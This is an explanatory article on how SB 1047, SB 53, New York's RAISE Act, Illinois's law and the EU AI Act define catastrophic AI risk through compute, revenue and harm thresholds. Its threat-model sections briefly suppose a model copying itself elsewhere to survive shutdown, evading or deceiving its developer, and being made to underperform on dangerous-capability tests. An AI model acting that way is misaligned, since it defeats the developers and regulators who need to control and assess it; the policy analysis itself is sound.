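# The catastrophe scenarios built into frontier AI laws: SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU AI Act

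## What these laws are and how they describe a catastrophe

Frontier AI laws are statutes and bills that aim to prevent very large harms by placing duties on the developers of frontier models, the small group of general-purpose AI models that are most capable at any given time. General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, such as writing software or answering chemistry questions. The harms these laws address are mass death, destruction on the scale of a billion dollars, and loss of human control over models. Most AI legislation deals with other matters, such as discrimination in hiring, faked images and the safety of children who talk to chatbots.

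The European Union and three American states have enacted frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report incidents to the state. None of the three states requires a company to get its approval before releasing a model.

| Jurisdiction | Law | Date | Status in December 2026 | Main term for the harm |
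|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Act in force August 2024; Code July 2025 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Systemic risk |
| California | SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Never law: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Critical harm |
| California | SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk |
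| New York | RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) | Signed 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk (critical harm in the first version) |
| Illinois | SB 315, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Catastrophic risk |

New York's law has two signing dates because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the legislature's bill in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment the following March. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amended text as closer to California's law, with the same thresholds for models and companies. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through a state portal by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York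 RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, but two of its duties do not begin until 2028. One is a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party, which Illinois is the first state to require and which starts in January 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). The other is the duty to publish a safety framework (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). In its first year, the law will therefore mainly require reports on new models and on incidents.

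Congress has passed nothing comparable. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The House bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would limit what states may demand of AI developers, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order doesn't repeal a statute, and the three state laws stand.

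### Four kinds of catastrophe

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where engineers ask who might attack a system and how. In AI, it means an account of who or what causes a harm, through what steps, and with what result. Four broad kinds of threat model recur in the debate over these laws.

- **Misuse** is harm that a person brings about deliberately with a model's help. A member of a cult asks a model how to grow a pathogen, follows the advice and releases the result in a subway station.
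- **An accident** is harm that nobody intends and that comes from a plain failure. A hospital network lets a model set drug doses, the model confuses two units of measurement, and patients die overnight before the staff notice.
- **Loss of control** means that a model acts outside the control of those responsible for it, in a way they cannot readily correct or stop. A company tells a model to repair its servers; the model copies itself to a machine elsewhere and keeps running there after the engineers switch off the original.
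- **Slow or structural harm** has no single moment at which it happens. Banks and ministries hand one decision after another to AI models over ten years, each step lawful and convenient, until nobody is left who could check the decisions or take them back.

The categories overlap. A thief who steals a model and sets it loose has committed misuse and may also have caused a loss of control. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A developer can guard against the cult member by training the model to refuse or by screening customers. Neither measure does much about a model that copies itself, which the developer has to monitor.

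### How a definition carries a threat model

We can infer SB 53's threat model from which models it covers, what sort of damage it counts and what it requires companies to do about that damage, because each of these choices includes some scenarios and excludes others. The law doesn't describe how fifty people might die, and no statute in the table contains a story like the four above.

A law describes a catastrophe mainly through seven of its parts. The coverage trigger determines which models and companies the law applies to, and therefore where the danger has to start. The harm threshold sets the smallest event that counts. The pathway is the route to the harm, such as help with a weapon, and the causal link is how much the model or its developer must have contributed to it. Exclusions remove cases that would otherwise qualify. Duties show when the drafters thought a developer could still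 prevent harm, and reporting rules show which events they regarded as warnings.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence that covers the size of harm, the pathway and the causal link. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces it in full. The definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a developer's duties begin before anyone is hurt and extend only to dangers that someone could have foreseen.

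The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. In SB 53, deployment means making the model available to a third party, so that word alone would cover customers with bad intentions. The other three words cover a model that is still inside the company, so the catastrophe can begin before any customer has used it. A stored model does nothing, so including "storage" makes most sense if somebody might steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

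This conduct must also "materially contribute" to the harm. The developer's model need not be the only cause, or even the main one, so the wording can cover misuse scenarios, in which a person uses the model to cause the harm.

The definition requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, "arising from a single incident". This single-incident requirement excludes harm that accumulates over years across millions of users, however large the total.

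Last, the incident must involve "a frontier model doing any of the following", and the law lists only three pathways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of the developer or user. The model is the grammatical subject of every item. This is odd in the case of weapons, because somebody has to build and release the weapon, but the text mentions that person only indirectly, through the word "assistance".

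The cult member's attack fits the definition if it could hurt more than fifty people and the model's help reached expert level. The model that copied itself fits the third pathway, but it is a catastrophic risk only if mass injury or enormous damage could foreseeably follow. The slow surrender of decisions does not fit because it involves no incident and follows none of the pathways.

The hospital example is harder to classify. It involves a single incident and could easily have enough victims, but a mistaken dose is not murder or assault in the ordinary sense, because nobody intended it, and the model did not evade anyone's control. Although a prosecutor might argue otherwise, even an accident that kills hundreds of people seems to fall outside the plain wording of the definition.

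The statute excludes information that the public could find in much the same form elsewhere, so the cult member's attack would not count if a library book would have served as well. It also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, including the army's lawful use of a model. A large developer must describe how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, a requirement that makes sense only if a model could work against the company that built it. The developer must also report a model that deceives it, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt, evidently because the drafters regarded deception as an early stage of something worse.

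### The executive order of 2023

The three pathways have an American precursor in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Among other things, the order required companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful models, which it called "dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications. The order's definition covered large models with broad training data and a wide range of uses if they performed well, or someone could easily modify them to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety.

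The order listed three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, eight months before SB 53 became law.

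The order's influence on these laws is easiest to show in the amount of computation that makes a model a frontier model. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's, and California and New York use the same figure. For the pathways to catastrophe, the evidence is only a close resemblance. The order and SB 53 both list weapons, cyberattack and evasion of control, in the same sequence. SB 1047, which came between them, named weapons and cyberattacks but had no separate pathway for a model that evades control, so SB 53 is closer to the order in that respect. The order attached deception to its third example, and SB 53 includes it among the incidents that a developer must report.

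The state laws also separate the definition of the danger from the definition of the model. They identify models by computation alone, and their definitions of the danger require a minimum toll from a single incident. The order described what a model could do, and a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. It set no threshold for deaths or dollar losses. Because the order introduced its examples with "such as", it could have covered a danger it didn't list, while SB 53 covers only the dangers it lists.

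### What the legislatures wrote about their reasons

A definition shows what a law acts on, but it may not cover everything the drafters feared. They may have left out other dangers because a compromise required it, because another statute already dealt with them, or because they saw no workable rule. American bills sometimes open with legislative findings, which state why the legislature is acting. Findings impose no duties, but readers can compare the stated motives with the operative text. The two differ in both of California's bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, but in opposite directions.

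Only one of SB 1047's four findings described a danger. In the copy of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the legislature warned that future AI, "if not properly subject to human controls", might "be used to create novel threats" to public safety, including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities. Apart from the mention of human controls, this finding is about misuse. The rest of the bill went further and contained most of its language on loss of control. The bill's definition of critical harm included serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of model weights.

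The first two of SB 53's sixteen findings, on California's industry and the benefits of AI, repeat SB 1047's almost word for word, and about half of the sixteen concern transparency, incident reports or whistleblowers. The legislature now attributes the danger to "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives three examples: hacking with the help of AI, attacks with biological agents, and loss of control. SB 1047 dealt with loss of control in its provisions but not in its findings. This time, however, the findings are broader than the definition of catastrophic risk. "Malfunctions" would naturally include the hospital's dosing error, which the definition appears not to cover.

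In another finding, the legislature acknowledges a danger it chose not to address: models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk", and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The definitions don't reflect this concern. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, as a neighboring finding states, so the coverage trigger doesn't show that it considered only the largest models dangerous.

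The Illinois act has no findings that would allow such a check. The text the legislature sent to the governor, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes straight from its short title to its definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's copy of a different Illinois bill shows findings close to California's, including the one about smaller companies, but they are not part of the act that became law. Illinois thus shares California's account of what counts as a catastrophic risk but has not put its own reasons on record.

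## Which models count: compute, cost and revenue triggers

All the frontier AI laws select models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, ten times as much, and the American texts usually add a cost or revenue condition.

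| Law | Which models | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption that the provider can contest | Any provider |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute costs; or a covered model that someone trains further with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million | Any developer |
| RAISE Act, first version | More than 10^26 FLOP, plus certain smaller models derived from such models | Over $100 million spent in total on compute for training frontier models |
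| SB 53; RAISE Act, final version | More than 10^26 FLOP | Any developer for the lighter duties; over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier ones |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. The provider can rebut this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, and the Commission can designate other models on other criteria. SB 53 doesn't let developers rebut its threshold in this way. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of how much they could help a terrorist.

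### The money conditions

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training run cost more than $100 million, as reasonably assessed by the developer using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. Below that price, the cost condition determines which models count. At 50 cents, for example, a developer could use 2×10^26 operations before the bill applied. Falling prices would therefore have exempted increasingly powerful models, and the bill also raised its dollar amounts each year with inflation. The cost condition is hard to explain as a judgment about danger, since a lower training cost doesn't make a model safer, but it makes sense as protection for start-ups and universities.

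The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Whoever fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. In AGORA's copy of the final text, a model fine-tuned with less compute counts as a "derivative", for which the original developer is still responsible, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the text seems to treat a model that somebody retrains for a few thousand dollars to stop it refusing requests as neither a covered model nor a derivative. This is probably a drafting slip. The drafters evidently wanted the original developer to stay responsible for models fine-tuned with less compute. The bill also names the removal of safeguards as one kind of modification, and nothing in it suggests that the drafters thought this would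 be expensive.

SB 53 replaced SB 1047's condition on a model's training cost with one on the developer's revenue. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue conditions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A smaller frontier developer must still publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework or summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Amendments made in response to opposition narrowed the bill by raising the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, among other changes (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

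Revenue is an odd measure of how dangerous a laboratory might be. Under SB 53, a company that had raised $5 billion from investors, sold nothing, and used its model only for its own research would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would therefore have no duty to describe how it manages the risk of the model circumventing oversight during internal use, even though that risk doesn't depend on having customers.

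The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have counted this company as a large developer because the bill's test was cumulative spending on training compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that using compute costs to identify risky models could be too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. New York's amended text uses California's $500 million revenue figure instead. It also exempts universities engaged in research and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains.

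### A worked example

A developer can estimate training compute before starting a run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by 6. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction takes about four more.

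Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with almost four times the EU's compute threshold is still at less than half of California's. The EU presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, but California doesn't count it as a frontier model, regardless of its developer's revenue.

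Now suppose that a developer takes a model of this size and adds a very long run of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Writing out the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes another six. With 20 trillion tokens of attempts, the extra compute is:

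8 × (405 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The total is now about 1.03×10^26, just over California's threshold. SB 53 explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model has become a frontier model even though its parameter count hasn't changed. The EU count is also cumulative, a point repeated in the European Commission's guidelines (2025), but this model was already above the EU threshold.

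Whether California's law covers the model depends on whether generating the attempts counts as training, which the statute leaves open. If only the learning counts, the reinforcement-learning run comes to 4.9×10^25 FLOP and the total to 8.7×10^25, so the model is not covered.

SB 1047's fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already above the threshold, and its main rule didn't mention later training. The developer of the same model could therefore have argued that SB 1047 never applied because neither run exceeded 10^26 operations by itself, an argument that isn't available under SB 53.

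### What the thresholds assume about danger

A compute trigger makes sense only if more computation tends to produce more dangerous models. This assumption comes from scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute tend to perform better (Curl, 2025, *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*). General ability at chemistry or programming plausibly carries over to weapons and hacking, though better performance doesn't always mean more danger. Legislatures chose 10^25 and 10^26 operations as the points where scrutiny begins, but models don't change abruptly at either threshold.

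The triggers also imply that the danger will arise, at least at first, in a few rich companies. SB 1047 makes this explicit by pairing a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a training cost threshold of $100 million. SB 53 drops the cost condition, but most companies still can't afford a training run of that size, and the law's revenue condition narrows the group further.

The third assumption is that a developer can predict how much compute a model will use. SB 1047 required a developer to have a safety protocol and the means of shutting a model down before training began, when nobody could yet test what the model could do, so the trigger had to be something the developer could calculate in advance. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it "intends to use" enough compute. But the total is harder to predict when later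 training also counts. In the example above, the developer might release the model in the spring, decide in the summer to continue with reinforcement learning, and end up with a frontier model it had never planned.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with capability and that regulators can measure it early and check it from outside, which they can't do with most alternatives. They proposed using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and warned against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a report commissioned by Governor Newsom, adds the legal argument that thresholds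 keep a law narrow and its burdens proportionate. The institute also concedes that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete.

In her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support rules based on compute thresholds. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of a related objection to judging models by size.

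The relation between compute and capability changes partly because training methods improve. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) observes that leading laboratories have trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones needed, and warns that legal definitions in FLOP may stop serving their purpose. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 2×10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take 5×10^25 in 2028, and an equally capable model would then fall outside California's law.

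Distillation widens the gap. A small "student" model trained to imitate a large "teacher" can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less training compute. Curl suggests that California may have to add the teacher's compute to the student's, since a developer could otherwise train a large model and release only a distilled version that the law doesn't cover. The large model would still be a frontier model under SB 53 even if it were never released, so its developer would still have some obligations. The gap is more serious when one company distills another company's model. SB 53 has no clause for models distilled from large ones, though the first version of New York's law did.

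The triggers also don't cover what happens after training. A finished model may solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes a thousand attempts and keeps the best, but this inference-time compute doesn't count toward a threshold. A panel that Newsom convened in the fall of 2026 proposed a measure that comes closer to addressing this. Under the proposal, which is a recommendation for future legislation, developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

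Another objection is that compute doesn't measure how people use a model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a threshold may miss a small system on which critical infrastructure depends, while covering a huge model that few institutions use. They note that EU law ties systemic risk to the capabilities of "the most advanced" models, although smaller models can also spread errors or discrimination widely. They are concerned with damage that spreads through connected institutions, an idea they take from financial regulation, and a better way of counting FLOP would not address that.

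How well a compute threshold works depends on the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. It is a reasonable starting point if the fear is that models will learn to deceive the people who monitor them, and that the most capable models will do so first. It works much less well against misuse, because a cult member who wants to grow a pathogen doesn't need the best model, only one that is good enough. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, may reach that level later than the leading models do, and more efficient training may keep its compute below the threshold.

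The expert report that Newsom commissioned recommended considering test results, the number of commercial users and the level of risk as well as compute, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. In SB 53's findings, the legislature praised the expert group's "sound principles", but it kept compute as the trigger for models and added only a revenue trigger for companies. These triggers are easy to apply. Tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until a model exists, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to make its model do badly on them.

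### Models built on other companies' models

When compute is counted across several stages, it may be unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original. Many companies fine-tune open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, and Curl thinks SB 53 appears to include the original model's compute. He gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and has the revenue of a large company. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer. It might not know that it did, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used.

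The definition of "frontier developer" gives Airbnb a better defense than Curl allows. In AGORA's copy, the definition is based on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and Airbnb would have used only the small amount needed for its own fine-tuning. A court could still read the clause to cover Airbnb, because the compute total it refers to includes the original training run.

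Reading the law in Airbnb's favor would let a start-up take a near-frontier open-weight model, spend 5×10^25 FLOP of its own on making it much better at finding security flaws, and remain outside the statute. Curl sees the same danger with application companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools, and Harvey, which serves lawyers. He would count all the compute behind a model but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb.

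### How many models exceed the thresholds

SB 53 doesn't require developers to state a model's training compute in their public reports, so the available figures for how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP are outside estimates and forecasts. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that outside analysts put only a few models above that level. The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) cites the research group Epoch AI's projection of about ten by 2026. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These projections are consistent if the number roughly triples during 2026.

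In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's lower threshold within months. There must be fewer companies than models, since one developer often trains several. California's revenue condition reduces the number of companies further, but a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation can still meet it because affiliates' revenue counts.

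If the forecast for 2030 is right, ordinary commercial models will by then be trained with 10^26 FLOP. The legislature would have to raise the threshold or regulate far more developers than it intended.

### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary law, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged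 one. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July delayed duties for other kinds of AI but left those for general-purpose models on schedule.

California considered giving an agency similar power. Under SB 1047, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds from 2027, while the dollar amounts stayed in the statute. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust who counted as a developer, but the legislature removed this power. SB 53 now requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Any change needs another act of the legislature because the statute authorizes only recommendations, contrary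 to Curl's claim that the department can update the definition itself.

The department must consider thresholds in federal and international rules, the views of interested parties, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Most of these considerations favor a compute threshold over tests of what a model can do.

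The instructions to both authorities also imply that the danger lies in the most advanced models. California's department is to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", and the Commission is to follow the state of the art. As the best models improve, following these instructions would tend to raise the threshold. This would spare smaller companies and keep the list of models short enough for officials to study. But a model that could help to make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2030, when a higher threshold might no longer cover it.

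The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until 1 June 2026. As of August, the state's official list of reports due, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer et al., 2026), called the choice of which companies to cover one of the early decisions that will shape how California handles AI risks for years.

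## How much harm counts as a catastrophe

A model that exceeds the compute threshold poses a catastrophic risk in the legal sense only if the harm it might do reaches a minimum size. American drafters have set this minimum at three different levels.

| Text | Casualties | Money | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million in damage, except in the weapons pathway | No |
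| RAISE Act, first version | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage | No |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |

New York later gave up its figure of 100 and adopted California's 50.

The word "casualties" normally includes the injured, and emergency services call an event a mass casualty incident when it produces more patients than local ambulances and hospitals can handle. Twenty patients might meet that standard in a rural county, while sixty might not in Los Angeles. SB 53 avoids this uncertainty by setting a fixed number, but it doesn't define "serious injury". California's Penal Code defines the similar phrase "serious bodily injury" to include concussions and broken bones. If a court borrowed that definition, an incident in which 51 people each broke an arm would reach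 the threshold.

SB 53 seems to count deaths and injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. It doesn't combine casualties with property damage, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

SB 1047's damage threshold, like its cost condition, would have risen with inflation. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is fixed, so it will slowly become easier to reach as prices rise. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in 2035 would be worth about $745 million in 2025 dollars.

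### What the qualifiers do

SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk and defines neither adjective. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have anticipated it, so a company presumably couldn't escape its duties by declining to test. "Material" means roughly that the risk is large enough to matter. The statute sets no probability threshold, so a developer whose tests suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly attack can't tell from the text whether that risk is material. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends in part on how useful the activity is and how much it would cost to make it safer, whereas a risk can be material however useful the model is.

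This vagueness matters for employees as well as companies. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and warns that it may discourage people from coming forward. A risk of 49 deaths appears not to qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. However, employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, which helps those who can't tell whether a flaw threatens 40 people or 400.

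In SB 53, "materially contribute" describes the causal link between the model and the harm. SB 1047 used "caused or materially enabled", which seems slightly stricter because enabling something means making it possible, not just adding to it. Suppose a gang already has chlorine gas and a plan that would seriously injure thirty people, and a model's expert advice on spreading the gas raises the number to eighty. The model has contributed to an incident with more than fifty victims, and SB 53 doesn't require it to account for more than fifty by itself. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that the gang was able to attack anyway.

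The statute doesn't define "single incident" either. LawAI points out that one model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times without creating a catastrophic risk. The drafters seem to have had one large attack in mind, and the definition leaves out smaller, separate attacks as well as slow harms. If a model gave the same nerve agent recipe to thirty people who had never met, and each of them killed five others, 150 people would die in thirty incidents, none of them large enough to count.

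The last qualifier, near the end of the operative text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), excludes a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, from property damage and property loss. The legislature gave no reason, but the definition of property suggests one. It includes "intangible property", which naturally covers shares, so without the exclusion a 0.1 percent fall in the share price of a trillion-dollar company would amount to a $1 billion loss. Share prices also move on news of events that injured nobody. On 30 November 2026, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was replacing outside software with its own, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

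The exclusion covers only a loss in the value of equity, so a model that stole $2 billion of shares from a broker's customers would still cause a loss of property. It also does not mention bonds, bank deposits or cryptocurrency.

### Four cases under both Californian texts

In each of these cases, assume that the risk was foreseeable and that a covered model played a material part.

If a terrorist used a model's expert help to release a chemical weapon in a shopping center, the attack might seriously injure sixty people and kill no one. SB 53 covers this risk because a single incident would harm more than fifty people. Under SB 1047, the answer would have depended on whether sixty injuries count as "mass casualties", which they probably do. SB 1047's weapons provision had no alternative threshold in dollars, so an attack that contaminated a port but hurt only a few people would have had to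 qualify as one of the "other grave harms" of comparable severity that the bill also covered.

Suppose a model, without human supervision, carries out five related cyberattacks on electricity companies, and each causes $300 million of damage. SB 1047 expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, so the damage would have been added together, and the $1.5 billion total would have been three times its $500 million threshold. SB 53 requires a single incident with more than $1 billion of damage. A court might treat the five attacks as one incident if the model broke into a software supplier that all five companies used. Five separate break-ins over six months would be much harder to combine.

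SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ in which losses count toward their dollar thresholds. For attacks on critical infrastructure, AGORA's copy of SB 1047 refers to "damage", while SB 53 counts damage to property or loss of property. Much of the cost of a cyberattack may come from lost business and staff overtime, which are not obviously property. A blackout that cost a region $1.2 billion could therefore fall below SB 53's threshold, even if it were a single incident.

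In another case, a model's attack on a bank's computers does $50 million of direct damage and reduces the value of the bank's shares by $2 billion. SB 53 counts only the $50 million because it excludes losses in share value. SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no such exclusion, so a lawyer could at least have argued that the shareholders' losses were damage resulting from the attack. That argument would be weak if the shares recovered within a week and stronger if the loss lasted.

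Neither text mentions human extinction, but both cover it if it happens through a listed pathway. A pathogen that spreads from one release and kills everyone would clearly qualify. The word "single" is harder to apply if a model evades its developer's control and spends two years acquiring money, servers and weapons before anybody dies, because it isn't obvious which of these events is the incident. A sensible reading would treat the escape and everything that follows from it as one incident. No court could rule after human extinction, so the definition matters only beforehand, when a developer decides which risks to assess.

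### One threshold for every size of disaster

SB 53 puts an incident that injures 51 people in the same legal class as the end of humanity, although the second would kill about 160 million times as many people as the first would injure. A large developer must assess and manage both risks under the same framework and summarize its assessments in the same kind of report. The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation but cannot exceed $1 million per violation, even if the developer neglected a risk to all human life.

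A single threshold also excludes a risk of 50 deaths while including a risk of 51 serious injuries. Any fixed number creates a sharp cutoff like this, but a definition without one would bring back the uncertainty of "mass casualties".

The threshold of fifty can be read as the point where duties begin, not as the worst harm the drafters could imagine. SB 53 supports this reading because it allows developers to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" when they assess dangerous capabilities, so a company can require stronger safeguards as the possible harm grows. The legislature also wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

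This shows that the drafters had more than small disasters in mind, but not that the law requires more care for larger ones, since the tiers are optional and the findings impose no duties. A court might treat larger harms differently when it interprets the word "material". In securities cases, the US Supreme Court decides whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability and magnitude. By that test, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction could be material even if the same chance of sixty injuries was not. But this would affect only whether a risk counts, and the developer would still decide how much to do about it.

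### The dispute of October 2026

The same numbers became controversial when Anthropic used them for a different purpose. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than fifty people. The risk also had to come through one of three listed pathways.

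In California, a developer must assess a risk of this size and describe how it is addressing the risk. Anthropic's draft made such a risk a condition for stopping a model and added the word "imminent", which SB 53's definition doesn't contain. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen might not meet the draft's condition until officials knew of a person about to try. If a model is escaping its developer's control, the danger may become imminent only when it is too late for a court to help.

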